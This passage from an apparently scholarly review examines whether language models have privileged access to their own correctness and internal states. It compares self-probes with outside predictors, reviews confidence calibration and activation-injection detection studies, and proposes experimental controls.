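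Even a label that experimenters calculate from a model's hidden states may be predictable from the input. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences into two classes by a model's activations. The model saw examples with their class labels and then predicted the labels of new sentences. Its success seemed to show that it could monitor its own activations.

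But simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the network processes them in context, matched or beat the model. When the labels came from a probe trained on randomly shuffled classes, and so were no longer linked to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common class. Stated confidence could likewise correlate with a hidden state because both depend on the question.

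Some evidence points the other way. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer a question correctly, using the models' activations after they read the question but before they wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and they outperformed baselines without access to the activations. The probes therefore probably don't rely on a shortcut specific to one dataset. They could still rely on a general shortcut, because the activations also encode detailed information about the question, and another model's activations might encode equally useful information.

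### Outsiders who predict a model's errors

If models had special knowledge of their own abilities, they should predict their own errors better than other models can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from an MMLU question, whether a given model would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success about as well, with 78.2% accuracy.

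These two accuracies are weak evidence by themselves. Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a rule that always predicted success would have done equally well.

When the predictors were also given the answer, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Qwen is more accurate on MMLU, at 83.5%, so it could more often identify a wrong answer. Subject knowledge therefore improved prediction more than being the model that had answered.

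Xiao and colleagues then trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to judge answers from other models. One version learned only from the graded answers of the model it would later judge. Another learned from the answers of eight models:

| Training data for the predictor | ECE, Llama3.1-8B | AUROC, Llama3.1-8B | ECE, Gemma3-27B | AUROC, Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the judged model | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
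| Answers from eight models | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

The predictor trained on eight models had a higher AUROC for both models, though it also had about eight times as many training examples. Both predictors are well calibrated about another model's answers without access to that model's states. They are much better versions of the topic table because they use the question, the wording of the answer and their own knowledge of the subject.

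The broader predictor also beat Llama3-70B's own P(True) by 0.265 in AUROC on MMLU. But the predictor had learned from thousands of graded answers and Llama had received no such training, so the difference doesn't show that Llama lacked the information. The predictor generalized less well to new datasets than to new models. It needed recalibration on 5% of a new dataset to match the calibration of a predictor trained on that dataset.

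### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives an outsider much more information. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked DeepSeek R1-32B 270 questions and varied the length of its reasoning. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56, little better than chance, with no reasoning to 0.851 with about 3,400 tokens of reasoning.

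They then gave the reasoning to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers that DeepSeek had considered and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each of them. The more evenly these probabilities were spread, the less certain DeepSeek seemed to be. This measure had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as that of DeepSeek's own confidence.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to read out and has to discover its uncertainty by writing down alternatives. The experiment shows that an outsider could do nearly as well from the visible text. But DeepSeek's confidence and the outsider's signal had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ordered the answers differently, and DeepSeek's confidence could still contain information that the outsider missed. On factual questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 even without reasoning. A model may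 also hold information that it doesn't use when it states a number.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used a text baseline built from eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. Adding a probe of the hidden states raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the hidden states contained information that these features did not. But eleven simple features are a weak baseline, and a language model that read the whole text might close the gap.

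*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined hidden states before the text had stated an answer. Across questions, those states did not predict correctness better than every reader of the visible text did.

### Questions on which models disagree

An outside predictor may do well because the model succeeds and fails on many of the same questions as other models, and this overlap can hide real privileged access. Suppose two models, X and Y, agree in their success or failure on 80 of 100 questions. A signal that perfectly predicts Y's success contains no information specific to X, but it is right about X on those 80 questions and wrong on the other 20.

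In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) designed a test to address this problem, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained a self-probe to predict the model's success from its own activations after it read the question, and outside probes to predict the same successes from another model's activations.

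On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. On factual questions, they predicted correctness better than probes of another model's activations for only one of the three models, and in mathematics for none. But the models' answers matched in correctness on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so the outside probes could predict one model's success from another's.

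The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have succeeded by learning to reverse the other model's results. On factual questions, self-probes now did better than outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. Self-probes still had no advantage in mathematics.

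The factual advantage appeared at around layers 10 to 15 and grew in deeper layers. Ashuach and colleagues think it arises because models differ in how well they retrieve particular facts from memory. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem's structure, which is available to any model.

The advantage is small in absolute terms. One version of the analysis also used probes of the larger Qwen-3-32B. In that version, self-probes for the three original models gained between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on factual questions, averaged over layers, and not every gain was statistically significant. The published figures imply that the self-probes' AUROC on these questions was only about 0.50 to 0.57. In the best layers, the gain was as high as 0.081.

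The gap also can't establish that a particular model has private information. If Y's activations contain private information about Y's success, an outside probe trained on them to predict X's success will learn to use it, because the two models usually succeed or fail together. When only one of them succeeds, this information misleads the outside probe and lowers its score. X's self-probe could then score higher even if X had no private information. The gap would still show that at least one of the two models has some, and since it appeared for all three models, it is still the best evidence here for privileged information about correctness.

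### A probe's access is not the model's report

Ashuach and colleagues' result concerns what a trained classifier can extract from a model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses, or can use, this information when it states its confidence.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probes predicted correctness better than the models' verbalized predictions did. Xi and colleagues found that their probe's calibration curve lay close to the diagonal, while the verbalized values were miscalibrated mainly at the high end of the scale.

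A probe's advantage over stated confidence can shrink when researchers exclude cases where the answer appears early. Reasoning text sometimes states the final answer before the reasoning ends, which makes the probe's task easier. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed such cases from one comparison, leaving 423 forecasts. The probe's AUROC was then 0.055 higher than that of stated confidence, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so the advantage could be due to chance.

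A probe can succeed where the model's report fails, so a poor report doesn't show that the information is missing. Experiments that alter a model's activations can distinguish missing information from a failure to report it, because the experimenter knows what changed.

### Confidence in reports about inner states

Lindsey steered a model's activations towards a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected "thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection had a suitable strength and location. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

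Singh and colleagues doubt that such answers are specifically about the model's activations. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had seemed able to detect injections, but they often mistook the prompt for an injection. When the researchers offered "input manipulation" as a separate option, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart, so they may have been responding to anything unusual.

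Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, also asked models about changes to their activations. Eight open models from seven families answered benchmark questions. Ferrara altered their activations in some runs and changed nothing in the sham runs, then asked each model whether its computation had changed and how sure it was.

No model's yes-or-no answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs. For the two models Ferrara tested most thoroughly, AUROC over 11,216 pairs of runs was 0.5007. The information was present in the same two models' activations, where probes identified altered runs with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that Ferrara had trained for the task gave the correct report in all 200 test runs, so the method could detect a successful report.

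The confidence ratings looked more promising. For each model, Ferrara calculated how well confidence separated correct reports from incorrect ones. Two of the eight models were above chance:

| Model | AUROC | 95% interval | Reports scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.647 | 0.577 to 0.719 | 190 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.587 | 0.522 to 0.651 | 178 |

Qwen reported no change in all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs, so its reports were correct only in the sham runs. Separating correct from incorrect reports was therefore the same task as separating sham runs from altered ones. The 0.647 reflects the fall in confidence when Ferrara altered the activations, from an average of 0.858 in sham runs to 0.620 in altered runs. It does not show that the model could recognize when its reports were right.

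The same figures show that Qwen's confidence was poorly calibrated. It averaged about 0.74 over all 190 reports, but only 51% of them were correct.

The drop in confidence, which didn't appear in the yes-or-no answers, could be a sign that some information about the change reached the model's report. But altering activations can also disturb the calculation that produces the confidence number, lowering it without the model detecting the change. A comparison with sham runs can't separate these explanations.

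GLM's result is weaker. The model did report a change in a few runs, so whether its answer was correct did not exactly match whether the run was altered or sham. When Ferrara measured how well its confidence separated altered runs from sham runs, the AUROC was 0.571, and the lower bound of the interval was 0.503. He also singled out the two highest of eight results without correcting for the number of models. If all eight models had been at chance, there would still have been a probability of about 18% that at least one interval would lie entirely above 0.5. Qwen's result would survive a standard correction, but GLM's would be borderline.

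### Controls that bear on access

The simplest control is to compare answers within a topic, which lowers the topic table's AUROC from 0.8125 to 0.5. Topics still contain easy and hard questions, so a stricter control compares right and wrong attempts at the same question. Any signal based on the question alone then gives both attempts the same score. This control matters because the CALIBER experiments suggested that much of the discrimination in trained models may come from telling easy questions from hard ones.

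A model's attempts at the same question differ in their text, so someone who knows the subject can often tell which is right. A test of whether the model has privileged access to its own states therefore needs outside observers who see the same question, reasoning and answer. These observers should also have knowledge similar to the model's and as much training on graded answers. Ferrara proposes observers of increasing strength, from a fresh copy of the same model to a stronger model and a trained classifier, but he used only the copy.

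In an ordinary run, a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so a copy that reads exactly the same text goes through the same internal states as the original. The copy is an outside observer only if its prompt differs or if the experimenter changes the original's activations.

Disagreement subsets, the questions that exactly one of two models got right, could be used to test stated confidence as well as probes. Researchers could check whether the model that answered correctly was also the more confident one. They would first have to convert each model's confidence to ranks, since one model may state higher numbers on everything. They would also have to match the questions by topic, because if one model were better at geography and the other at chemistry, both could pass the test by basing their confidence on topic alone.

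Causal interventions, such as the steering experiments on stored confidence, can change a model's state while the visible text stays the same. These experiments show that an internal state affects the report, but a rule that sets confidence by topic also works through internal states. Changing the model's representation of "geography" could change its confidence too.

A more telling experiment would disrupt a model's recall of particular facts without changing the questions. If the model's confidence depends on whether it can recall a fact, its confidence should fall on the affected questions and stay the same on others in the same topic. A topic table would give the same numbers as before. The experiment would need sham runs, and random changes that disturb the output as much as the targeted ones do, because general damage could also lower confidence. Ferrara tried to match random changes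 in this way for two models and got a close match for only one.

Aoki and colleagues held the text constant in a different way. They told four models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score, without disclosing that the score came from a probe of the models' activations. Someone reading the conversation couldn't tell what the score measured. The sentiment probe's output tended to rise even when the scores were random, and real feedback had small effects that were inconsistent across models and datasets. The experiment tested control of internal states, not reports about them, but it could be adapted to confidence by asking for a confidence rating after the same sentence while varying only the internal state.

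Passing all of these tests would show that a model has privileged access to its own states, but not that it performs the second-order computation Singh and colleagues require. A model in which failed recall directly lowered the reported confidence would also pass, even if it didn't represent the failure as a failure. Singh and colleagues therefore call for experiments in which the two accounts predict different reports, and for evidence about the mechanism inside the model.
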